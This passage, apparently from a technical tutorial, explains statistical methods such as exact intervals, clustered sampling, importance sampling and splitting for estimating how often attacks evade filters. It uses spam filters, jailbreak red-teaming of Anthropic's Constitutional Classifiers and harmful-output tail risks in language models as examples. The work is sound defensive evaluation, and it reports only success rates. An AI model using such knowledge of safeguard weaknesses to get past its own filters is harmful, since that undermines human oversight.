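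With 10 evasions in 1,000 draws, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.0048 to 0.0183. Hoeffding's inequality gives $\pm 0.043$ for the same data, so its interval runs from 0 to 0.053. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true loss at least 95% of the time whatever that loss is, and usually a little more often, because evasions come in whole numbers. Both methods require independent draws and a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who wants to check the results along the way needs the wider bounds described in the section on early stopping.

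### Why rare evasions are expensive

An accuracy of $\pm 0.01$ is useless for a filter that lets through one attack in 10,000. The evaluator then cares about the error relative to the loss, which is

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{L} = \sqrt{\frac{1-L}{nL}} .$$

When $L$ is small, a relative standard error of 10% requires $n$ to be about $100/L$, which is roughly 9,500 draws for the message filter and a million for a loss of $10^{-4}$. Either sample contains about 100 evasions. These provide nearly all the information, though most of the budget goes to draws that fail to evade the classifier.

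Whether a million draws is feasible depends on the judge. An automated judge that costs one cent per attack would cost 10,000 dollars in total. An expert who spends five minutes on each attack would need about 40 working years. Importance sampling and splitting, the subjects of the next section, can reach the same accuracy with far fewer draws.

### When no attack succeeds

The usual standard error formula fails when a sample contains no evasions. Substituting $\hat L = 0$ gives a standard error of zero, as though the filter were certainly perfect. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010) encountered this problem in *Active Risk Estimation* when they tested their confidence intervals on spam. Small samples regularly contained no errors, so the interval shrank to a single point, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

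The exact calculation behind the earlier figure of 299 draws still works. For a 95% bound at any rate $\theta$, the probability of no evasions, $(1-\theta)^n$, has to be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\theta)} \approx \frac{3}{\theta}.$$

Showing that the evasion rate is below 10% takes 29 draws without an evasion, below 1% takes 299, below 0.1% takes 2,995 and below 0.01% takes 29,956. These numbers assign the whole 5% error probability to the upper limit. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval assigns half of it to the lower limit, so bringing its upper limit below 1% takes 368 draws without an evasion.

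If one of the 299 draws is an evasion, the 95% upper bound rises from 0.010 to 0.0158, which is too high to claim "below 1%". An evaluator who wants to be able to make that claim despite one evasion has to plan for 473 draws from the start.

Even when a 1% upper bound on a message's evasion rate is correct, an attacker who makes many attempts may still be likely to succeed. If the rate is 0.003, 299 draws produce no evasion with probability $0.997^{299}$, or 41%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.997^{1000}$, or 95%.

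The evaluator can calculate the required number of draws from the number of attempts the attacker makes. To keep the chance of any evasion in 1,000 attempts to at most 5%, the evasion rate per attempt can be no higher than about 0.00005. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 58,400 draws without an evasion. At these two percentages, the evaluator always needs about 58 times as many draws as the attacker makes attempts.

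### The worst attack in the sample

Some judges give each attack a damage score, for instance the share of a dangerous recipe that a language model revealed. An evaluator with such scores will want to report the worst one. Control engineers had the same problem with systems whose parameters they know only roughly, and computing the exact worst case for these systems is often intractable. *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, 1997) shows how many random cases an engineer has to try in place of the exact computation.

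Let $\varepsilon$ be a small fraction and $\delta$ an acceptable failure probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attacks score higher than the worst one in the sample, provided that

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)} .$$

We can show this by ranking all attacks by score and marking the worst fraction $\varepsilon$, with each attack weighted by its probability under the sampler. If at least one draw lands in the marked group, then at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attacks score higher than the worst attack in the sample. All $n$ draws miss the group with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and requiring this to be at most $\delta$ gives the formula. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula again gives 299 draws, because this is the zero-evasion argument with "evades" replaced by "ranks in the worst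 1%".

Chen and Zhou (2008) showed in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* that the formula gives the smallest sufficient sample size when the scores vary continuously. If many attacks share the same score, the formula can give a larger sample size than necessary.

The bound limits how many attacks are worse than the worst one found, but not how much worse they are. Suppose the highest score in 299 draws is 3 out of 12. The evaluator can claim that at most 1% of attacks score above 3, but those attacks could score anywhere from 4 to 12. If the sampler gives every variant of a 20-word message the same probability, that 1% could contain 950 billion variants. If the judge scores each attack only 0 or 1, one evasion in the sample makes the bound uninformative, because no attack can score above 1.

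The terminology in this field makes the mistake easy to make. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) describes a software package for control engineers that offers two kinds of random test. One estimates the probability that a system meets a requirement and sets the sample size with the Chernoff bound, which for this purpose is Hoeffding's formula. The other, called "worst-case performance estimation", reports the worst sampled case and uses the formula above. At $\varepsilon = t = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, the first test needs 18,445 draws and the second only 299, because the second supports a much weaker claim.

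Chen and Zhou also consider reporting a lower-ranked score instead of the highest, so that one freak result doesn't dominate. This takes far more draws than their numerical example suggests. In the example, an engineer with 8,000 draws can report the 101st-highest score and still be over 99.9% confident that at most 0.1% of cases are worse. For that bound to hold, at least 101 of the draws must land in the worst 0.1%, where only 8 are expected, so by their own formula the confidence is practically zero. Even using the second-highest score instead of the highest raises the required sample size from 299 to 473 at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

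### More inputs or more attacks per input

So far each attack was on a fresh message. Evaluators often do something else, which is to collect a modest number of inputs and run many attacks on each. Let $K$ be the number of inputs and $m$ the number of attacks on each one. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat L) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Km}.$$

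Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the evasion rate between inputs, and $\sigma_w^2 = E[\theta(1-\theta)]$ is the average variance of a single attack's outcome within an input. Running more attacks per input shrinks only the term with $\sigma_w^2$, so the error can't fall below $\sigma_b/\sqrt{K}$ however many the evaluator runs.

For the message filter, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.00089 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.0094. Suppose the evaluator can make 10,000 draws. One attack on each of 10,000 messages gives a standard error of 0.0010, and 100 attacks on each of 100 messages give 0.0031. With 1,000 attacks on each of 10 messages, the standard error is 0.0095, almost as large as the loss itself. That last design has a 35% chance of including no messages from the weak tenth that accounts for nearly all the loss. The evaluator would then estimate the loss at around 0.0004, less than a twentieth of its true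 value, and the estimate would look very precise because it was based on 10,000 draws.

Attacks on the same message are not independent evidence about the population, because once the evaluator knows that a message is weak, further evasions on it add nothing about how common weak messages are. In the extreme case, every message has an evasion rate of either 0 or 1. A second attack on the same message then always has the same result as the first, so the evaluator learns nothing by running it.

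Unless the evaluator can rule out such a filter, the sample size in a guarantee must be the number of messages, not the number of attacks. The 18,445 samples required by Hoeffding's inequality must then be separate messages, whatever the value of $m$. If 10 messages are each attacked 1,000 times with no evasions, the 95% upper bound on the average-attack loss is still 0.26, because $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05. Treating the 10,000 attacks as independent would wrongly lower the bound to 0.0003.

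Language-model evaluators regularly make this mistake. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for groups of related results. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, cites Miller for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small.

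The evaluator can fix this by computing one evasion share per input and dividing the standard deviation of the $K$ shares by $\sqrt{K}$. The resulting standard error automatically includes both variance terms. An evaluator who instead resamples the data to see how much the estimate varies has to resample whole inputs with all their attacks, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with questions and their paraphrases.

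If new inputs cost nothing extra, one attack per input is the best design. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for prompts and responses. But inputs often do cost something, because a person has to write each one and check it. Let $c_b$ be the cost of preparing an input and $c_w$ the cost of running and judging one attack. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost $K(c_b + m c_w)$ gives

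$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_b}{c_w}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}} .$$

Suppose preparing a message costs 1 dollar, an attack costs 1 cent, and the evaluator has 1,000 dollars. For the message filter, $m^*$ is about 32.

| Attacks per message | Messages | Total draws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 990 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 909 | 9,090 | 0.0014 |
| 32 | 757 | 24,224 | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 0.0014 |
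| 1,000 | 90 | 90,000 | 0.0032 |

The design with 90,000 draws is no more accurate than the one with 990. Any number of attacks per message between 10 and 100 is close to the best, so a rough estimate of the two variances is enough. A pilot with a few attacks per message can provide this estimate, but a pilot with only one can't separate the two variances.

Differences between inputs can account for most of the variance outside security as well. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the error of language-model evaluations into its sources. On a set of multiple-choice questions, it found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, while variations in the prompt explained 2.7%. Its budget plan therefore uses all the available questions before varying the prompts.

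All this assumes that the inputs represent a larger population. If the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of $N_0$ inputs, the between-input term is multiplied by $1-K/N_0$, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows for benchmarks. The term is zero once the evaluator has tested the whole list, and after that only more attacks per input can reduce the error. The resulting estimate applies only to the listed inputs.

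### Dividing the draws among attack families

Some families of attacks work much better than others. Suppose spammers use misspellings 70% of the time, synonyms 25% and text hidden in images 5%, with evasion rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2 respectively. The average-attack loss is $0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.25 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.0132$. In plain random sampling, about 7,000 of 10,000 draws would be misspellings, which contribute only about a twentieth of the loss.

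In stratified sampling, the evaluator decides how many draws each family gets and then weights the results. If family $j$ has weight $w_j$, estimated rate $\hat\theta_j$ and $n_j$ draws, each on a fresh message, then

$$\hat L = \sum_j w_j\hat\theta_j, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat L) = \sum_j \frac{w_j^2\,\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}{n_j}.$$

The variance is smallest when $n_j$ is proportional to $w_j\sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}$, a rule known as Neyman allocation. Here it gives about 3,300 draws to misspellings, 3,700 to synonyms and 3,000 to hidden text. The standard error falls from 0.0011 to 0.0007. Plain random sampling would need almost three times as many draws to reach the same standard error.

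Neyman allocation depends on the evasion rates, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, gives a two-step procedure in which the evaluator splits part of the budget equally among the families, estimates the standard deviations from that pilot, and uses them to divide the rest. This is risky when evasions are rare. With a pilot of 50 draws per family, there is a 58% chance that neither misspellings nor synonyms produce an evasion. If that happens, both have an estimated standard deviation of zero, and the procedure spends the rest of the budget on hidden text, leaving only 50 draws each for two families that make up 95% of attacks.

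*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) reports that others have found the same weakness. Among them, Cai and Rafi showed that a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split. In the spam example, an equal split without a pilot has a standard error of 0.00067, the same as the ideal allocation to two decimal places. An evaluator with only a vague idea of the rates should probably start with an equal split, or at least guarantee every family a minimum number of draws.

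Allocating the budget more carefully can still help. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs of the same task. They tested their method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration. Their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%. Uniform random sampling would need about twice the budget to narrow an interval that much.

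Stratifying also helps when the evaluator is unsure what attackers do. The evaluator applies the weights only at the end, so they can recompute the loss for a different mix of attacks without sampling more. If spammers started using hidden text half the time, misspellings 35% of the time and synonyms 15%, the loss would be about 0.10.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Sometimes inputs are plentiful but labels are scarce. For example, an email provider may have millions of messages but has to pay people to label them as spam or not. Active risk estimation picks the messages whose labels are likely to be most informative, then corrects the estimate for this selection.

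Sawade and colleagues start from a pool of unlabelled inputs and draw from it with probabilities $q(x)$ of the evaluator's choosing. If $\ell_i$ is the 0–1 loss on the $i$-th labelled input, the estimate is

$$\hat L = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i/q(x_i)}{\sum_i 1/q(x_i)} .$$

An input that was twice as likely to come up counts half as much, which removes the bias as the sample grows. Sawade and colleagues then derived the probabilities that minimise the error. Let $e(x)$ be the classifier's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong about $x$, and $\bar e$ the average of $e$ over the pool. The best choice for the 0–1 loss, taking the classifier's estimates at face value, is

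$$q(x) \propto \sqrt{(1-2\bar e)\,e(x)+\bar e^{\,2}} .$$

If the average is 0.02, an email on which the classifier is undecided between two labels is about 35 times as likely to be sampled as one on which it is certain. Sawade and colleagues tested the method on a spam filter trained on emails received up to February 2008, estimating its error rate on later emails, which was 0.0245. Labelling 70 emails chosen this way gave about as accurate an estimate as labelling 200 chosen at random.

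On a naive Bayes filter, the method did worse than random sampling. The filter was extremely confident about some of its mistakes, and the evaluator rarely picks an email that the filter is sure about, so those mistakes rarely enter the sample. Attackers make this problem worse, because Li and Vorobeychik's attacker who goes well past the decision boundary produces the confident mistakes that the method tends to skip.

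*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model, or a group of them, to predict where the classifier goes wrong. The method never labels the same input twice, and its weights allow for the shrinking pool, so the estimate is unbiased at every sample size. It also gives every input a minimum probability of being chosen. On image classifiers, this cut the labels needed by a factor of about four on the easier datasets and two on the hardest. On one small-data problem, using the classifier's own uncertainty was again worse than random sampling. A random forest, which is a quite different kind of model and takes little compute, did best there because its mistakes differed from the classifier's.

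In an evaluation under attack, the second model should at least come from a different family than the classifier, though attacks that fool one may still fool both. When an automated judge labels attacks for a cent each, using the second model saves little money, and plain sampling is simpler.

### Intervals for a published safety filter

Anthropic guards its Claude language models with filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological and other weapons. An attack here is a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising a harmful request so that the model answers it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, January 2025) tested one version of the filters on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds they had kept out of its training augmentations. The model blocked 14% of the attempts without the filters and 95% with them.

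A 5% success rate means about 284 successes. If the attempts were independent draws, the 95% interval would run from about 4.4% to 5.6%. Sharma and colleagues computed their error bars with the normal approximation, which nearly matches the exact interval at this sample size.

But all 5,681 attempts targeted the same ten requests about chemical weapons. The narrow interval is reasonable for those ten requests, except that many attempts share the same building blocks. For estimating the success rate on dangerous chemistry requests in general, the sample has only ten inputs. If the success rates on the ten requests had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the standard error would be about 0.95 points, and a 95% interval that allows for so few inputs would run from about 2.9% to 7.1%. Without any assumption about the spread, Hoeffding's inequality for ten inputs gives $\pm 43$ points.

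The requests probably differed a lot in difficulty. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues paid people to try to get an earlier prototype to answer ten requests, and the number of successful reports ranged from 4 for the hardest request to over 30 for the easiest. About 183 active participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten requests with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

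As before, the sample size is the number of testers, not the number of reports. If the participants worked independently, zero successes among 183 would give a 95% upper bound of 1.6% on the chance that a similar person finds such a jailbreak with similar effort. If the true chance were 0.5%, there would be a 40% chance that all 183 people fail, but a 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 people succeeds.

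*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor published a year later, describes a system that uses less compute. A simple detector reads the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The paper compares four designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target requests. It reports rates without intervals, so the table adds exact 95% intervals, treating each query by a human tester as an independent draw.

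| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The production system's rate is less than a third of the previous generation's, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four. The counts are weak evidence for this, though it may well be right. If the two systems had the same true rate, the counts would favour the production system at least this much about 15% of the time. Estimating a rate of 5 per million with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 20 million queries.

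Even these intervals are too narrow, because a tester who works on an attack for 30 hours sends many related queries. The testers also faced different target requests and bounty rules on some of the systems. The results apply only to testers like those in the bounty programme. None of them found a jailbreak that worked on all eight requests against the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

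## Importance sampling and splitting for rare evasions

When a filter lets through one attack in 10,000, nearly all the attacks drawn by plain sampling fail. Two established methods get more evasions into the sample. Importance sampling draws attacks from a different distribution that favours evasions, then corrects the estimate for the change. Splitting keeps the original sampler but proceeds in stages, copying the attacks that came closest to evading the filter at each one. Either method can reduce the number of draws needed by a factor of a hundred or more, but it can also give an estimate that looks precise and is far too low.

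### The importance-sampling estimator

Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the attack sampler draws attack $a$ on a given input, and let $q(a)$ be the probability of the same attack under the proposal distribution, which the evaluator draws from instead. Multiplying and dividing by $q(a)$ leaves the evasion rate unchanged:

$$\theta = \sum_a p(a)V(a) = \sum_a q(a)\,\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,V(a).$$

The right-hand side is an average over attacks from the proposal. So the evaluator draws $a_1,\dots,a_n$ from $q$ and computes

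$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(a_i)V(a_i), \qquad w(a)=\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The ratio $w(a)$ is the weight of the attack. If the proposal draws an attack ten times as often as the sampler would, that attack counts for a tenth as much. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can draw every evasion that the sampler can. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) states this condition for continuous inputs. Active risk estimation, from the previous section, makes a similar correction when it chooses which inputs to label.

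The variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_a \frac{p(a)^2V(a)}{q(a)}-\theta^2\right).$$

The estimator's variance would be zero for the proposal $q^*(a)=p(a)V(a)/\theta$, which draws only evasions, in proportion to their probabilities under the sampler. Every draw would then have weight $\theta$, so a single draw would give $\theta$ exactly. The evaluator can't build this proposal, because that requires knowing $\theta$ and which attacks evade, but a good proposal approximates it.

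Suppose $\theta$ is $10^{-4}$, and the evaluator has a proposal under which 10% of draws evade, all with the same weight. That weight must be 0.001, since $0.1 \times 0.001 = 10^{-4}$. The relative standard error is then $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1n)}$, the same as for plain sampling when the evasion rate is 10%. It falls to 10% after 900 draws, compared with about a million for plain sampling from the original sampler.

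To compute the weights, the evaluator must know both $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ for every attack drawn. This is easy for random transformations. With simulated attackers, the evaluator can change how often each combination of gains and costs is drawn and weight the combinations instead of the attacks. Importance sampling can't be used with human testers, because nobody can write down the probability that a tester tries a particular trick.

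Importance sampling also doesn't reduce the error that comes from differences between inputs, unless the proposal favours weak messages as well as effective attacks.

### Choosing the proposal

A proposal that produces more evasions can still give a worse estimate. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn about this in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, and the keyword filter from earlier shows how much worse the estimate can be. The cautious spammer, who alters each of the 20 words with probability 0.1, gets past the filter only by altering all three trigger words, so $\theta=0.001$.

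An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger words might try a proposal that alters every word with probability 0.8. More than half of the draws then evade, but most of them also alter around 14 of the other 17 words, which the cautious spammer almost never does. Such a message has a weight of about $4\times10^{-14}$. Nearly all of $\theta$ comes from messages with few other alterations, which the proposal rarely produces. With 1,000 draws, the evaluator would report less than a hundredth of the true rate more than nine times out of ten. By the variance formula, this proposal needs about 44 million times as many draws as plain sampling.

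A better proposal alters each of the three trigger words with probability 0.5 and leaves the other words at 0.1. Only 12.5% of its draws evade, but every evasion has the same weight, 0.008. It needs 700 draws for a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 99,900 for plain sampling. The first proposal is so poor because each irrelevant word adds variance. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, preferred splitting partly because importance sampling scales badly with the number of dimensions.

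The cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal automatically. The evaluator picks a family of proposals $q_\phi$ with adjustable settings $\phi$, and looks for the member closest to the ideal $q^*$. Closeness here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Minimising it from $q^*$ to $q_\phi$ is the same as choosing the settings that maximise

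$$\sum_{i} w(a_i)V(a_i)\ln q_\phi(a_i)$$

over a pilot sample, whose weights refer to the proposal that produced the pilot. In other words, the method fits the proposal to the evasions found so far, counting each by its weight.

For the keyword filter, let $\phi$ contain a separate alteration probability for each word. The formula then sets each word's probability to the weighted share of evasions in which that word was altered. Suppose a pilot of 20,000 draws alters each word with probability 0.2 and produces about 160 evasions. All of them alter the three trigger words, so the method sets those words' probabilities to 1. It sets the others to roughly 0.1, and the resulting proposal is almost ideal. Fewer than 50 further draws should be enough for a relative standard error of 10%. The evaluator should compute the final estimate from these new draws only, because reusing the pilot draws that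 were used to fit the proposal can bias it.

When evasions are too rare for a pilot sample to find any, evaluators usually start with an easier target, such as the 10% of attacks that the classifier scores as most harmless. They fit a proposal distribution to those attacks, sample new attacks from it, raise the target, and repeat.

However, setting a probability to exactly 1 can bias the estimate. If the filter also lets through some message with a plain trigger word, the new proposal can never draw that message. Capping the probability at a value such as 0.95 keeps every attack possible, although some may still be too rare to appear.

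### Keeping the weights under control

Unequal weights make a sample worth less than its size suggests. The effective sample size measures how much less:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_iV_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i (w_iV_i)^2}.$$

If 900 draws contain 90 evasions of equal weight, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 90. If one of the 90 has a weight of 0.1 and the others have 0.001, $n_{\text{eff}}$ drops to about 3.5, because that one evasion provides more than half of the total weight. When $n_{\text{eff}}$ is much smaller than the number of draws, the estimated relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, or 53% in this example. A low $n_{\text{eff}}$ is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable, but a high one doesn't guarantee that it is reliable, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ is calculated only from the evasions that were sampled.

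The simplest way to prevent huge weights is to mix the proposal with the original sampler. For each draw, the evaluator uses the original sampler with probability $\alpha$ and the proposal otherwise. The weight becomes

$$w(a)=\frac{p(a)}{\alpha p(a)+(1-\alpha)q(a)}\le\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, no weight can exceed 10, so even with a very poor proposal the evaluator needs only about ten times as many draws as with plain sampling. With a good proposal, the mixture adds few draws. In the example with $\theta=10^{-4}$, it raises the number needed from 900 to about 1,010.

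The cap applies only if the evaluator chooses between the two distributions once per attack. If the evaluator chooses again at every step, for instance at each word of the message, each word can contribute a factor of up to $1/\alpha$, so the general limit for 20 words is $1/\alpha^{20}$. With the poor proposal for the keyword filter and $\alpha=0.5$, an evasion that alters only the three trigger words has a weight of about 47 under word-by-word mixing, compared with at most 2 when mixing over whole attacks.

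Unequal weights also complicate the confidence bound. The Clopper–Pearson interval is based on a count of successes, so it doesn't apply to weighted draws. Evaluators usually calculate an interval from the sample variance instead, which is reasonable when the sample contains many evasions of similar weight and the proposal covers every important kind of evasion. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on either condition, but the number of draws it requires grows with the square of the largest possible weight. If weights are capped at 10, it needs 100 times as many draws as it does for plain sampling.

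### Harmful answers from language models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling on five open-weight language models trained to refuse harmful requests. For a fixed request, they sampled the model's answers, rather than attacks, to estimate the probability of a harmful answer. Their proposal distribution was a version of the same model, altered internally to give harmful answers more often. They used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to decide how strongly to alter it.

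Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on 313 undisguised harmful requests. For each, they drew 10,000 answers from the unaltered model as a reference and 1,000 from the altered one. The two estimates generally agreed. They report that importance sampling matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In further tests on flattery and invented facts, the advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

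Rare answers mattered a lot. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

The comparison is weakest at the lowest rates. If the true rate is $10^{-4}$, the reference sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average, and a count of one gives a 95% interval from $2.5\times10^{-6}$ to $5.6\times10^{-4}$. Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose reference sample contained no harmful answers. At a true rate of $10^{-4}$, a request would be left out 37% of the time, and the reference rates for the requests that remain are too high on average. Some of the paper's estimates are far below $10^{-4}$, including one of $5\times10^{-12}$, and 10,000 draws can't check those.

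They choose a model from the mixture at each step, so giving the unaltered model a share of $\alpha$ doesn't cap the weights at $1/\alpha$. They could also return to the unaltered model after a set number of steps, after which the weights would stop changing.

An evaluation under attack would also have to sample the attacks. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. The paraphrases were not meant to defeat the safety training, yet they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For the request with the estimate of $5\times10^{-12}$, one paraphrase had a probability of 0.0015. A tiny rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can reword the request.

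### Multilevel splitting

Splitting needs a score that shows how close a failed attack came to evading, such as the classifier's confidence that the input is harmless. The evaluator sets a series of levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$ for this score, where an attack that reaches $L_K$ is an evasion. Every attack that reaches one level has also reached all the levels below it, so

$$\theta=P(s\ge L_1)\times P(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\times\cdots\times P(s\ge L_K\mid s\ge L_{K-1}).$$

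A very small probability becomes a product of moderate ones, which are much easier to estimate. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw $N$ attacks, called particles, from the original sampler and score them.
2. Record the share that reaches the next level. These are the survivors, and the others drop out.
3. Copy survivors at random until there are $N$ particles again.
4. Change each copy through a series of small random moves, so that the copies spread out above the level.
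5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level is an evasion, then multiply the recorded shares.

The moves in step 4 form a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before. They must preserve the original sampler's probabilities among the attacks above the level. For a message, a move can pick a word at random, redraw its form from the sampler, and undo the change if the score falls below the level. If the moves simply pushed the score upwards, the later shares would be too high.

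Suppose a different filter scores a message by its number of altered words and lets it through at ten. The cautious spammer alters each of the 20 words with probability 0.1. The levels could then look like this:

| Altered words, at least | Share of the previous level | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 6 | 0.085 | 0.0113 |
| 7 | 0.212 | 0.0024 |
| 8 | 0.174 | 0.00042 |
| 9 | 0.144 | 0.000060 |
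| 10 | 0.119 | 0.0000072 |

With 1,000 particles, the relative standard error would be about 20% if the moves produced independent copies. With twenty moves per particle at each of the five later stages, the method would use about 101,000 queries in total. Plain sampling would need about 3.6 million draws for the same error.

More closely spaced levels reduce the error. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, gives the best variance one can expect from splitting, which corresponds to a relative standard error of

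$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\theta)}{N}}.$$

At a rate of $10^{-6}$ with 1,000 particles, the relative standard error is about 12%. Keeping half of the particles at each level would give 14%, and keeping a tenth would give 23%. All three figures assume independent copies. Bousquet warns that the Markov chains can increase the number of queries dramatically, so the number of particles is a poor guide to how many queries the estimate needs.

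### From image classifiers to language models

Webb and colleagues used splitting, which they trace to Kahn and Harris in 1951, to measure how often random changes to an input make a neural network fail. They set each level from the particles' scores, keeping the best-scoring tenth each time. The procedure would run forever if no failure existed, so they stopped when the running estimate fell below a chosen minimum and reported zero.

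The first test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Earlier work had specified 500 properties for this network and formally proved that 172 of them could fail. Splitting found a failure for each of the 172. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. Both methods correctly reported no failures for the other 328. On image classifiers, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

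The network was small enough to make this practical. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves each, one level takes about 10 million evaluations. At one cent per attack, the price of the automated judge in the previous section, each level would cost about $100,000. Webb and colleagues caution that their measure may be the wrong one for a deliberate adversary, who may find a failure that random changes almost never produce.

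Tit, Furon and Rousset followed in 2021 with *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*. *gRoMA* (2023), a paper on a tool for measuring robustness, cites it.

Splitting is harder to apply to language models because text can't be changed in small continuous steps. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) instead change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. They estimate how often a random input makes a particular word fragment the model's top choice, at rates from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. Importance sampling over the input text often found no such input and returned zero. Their method usually gives a nonzero estimate, but it relies on a distribution fitted to the activations, and a poor fit can make the estimate wrong. Activations that trigger the output may also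 not correspond to any real text.

The models tested were very small, with one, two or four layers. The best method depended on how errors were scored. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, which is often more appropriate for a safety filter, a rival method that tends to overestimate could do better.

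In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extreme responses using only the model's responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. They use a second language model to turn a list of random numbers into a prompt, so a small change to the numbers produces a related prompt. They score each response by its length or by how repetitive it is. They tested ten open-weight models and, for response length only, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

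The probabilities refer to prompts constructed in this way. Eshra and colleagues describe them as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A budget of 200 evaluations also limits accuracy. Splitting it into two levels of 100 and keeping a tenth of the samples at each level would give a relative standard error of at least 42% at a rate of 0.01.

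### When the proposal misses a route to evasion

In the earlier example, the evaluator estimates an evasion rate of $10^{-4}$ from 900 draws. Suppose all the evasions that the proposal favours use misspellings, but the filter also can't read text hidden in images. The original sampler evades the filter with hidden text at a rate of 0.0009, so the true evasion rate is 0.001. Each draw from the proposal has a probability of only $10^{-8}$ of being one of these hidden-text evasions.

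In 900 draws, the chance of seeing even one of them is about nine in a million. The evaluator almost certainly sees about 90 evasions of equal weight and reports a rate of 0.0001, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.00008 to 0.00012. The effective sample size of 90 looks adequate, even though the true rate is ten times the reported one.

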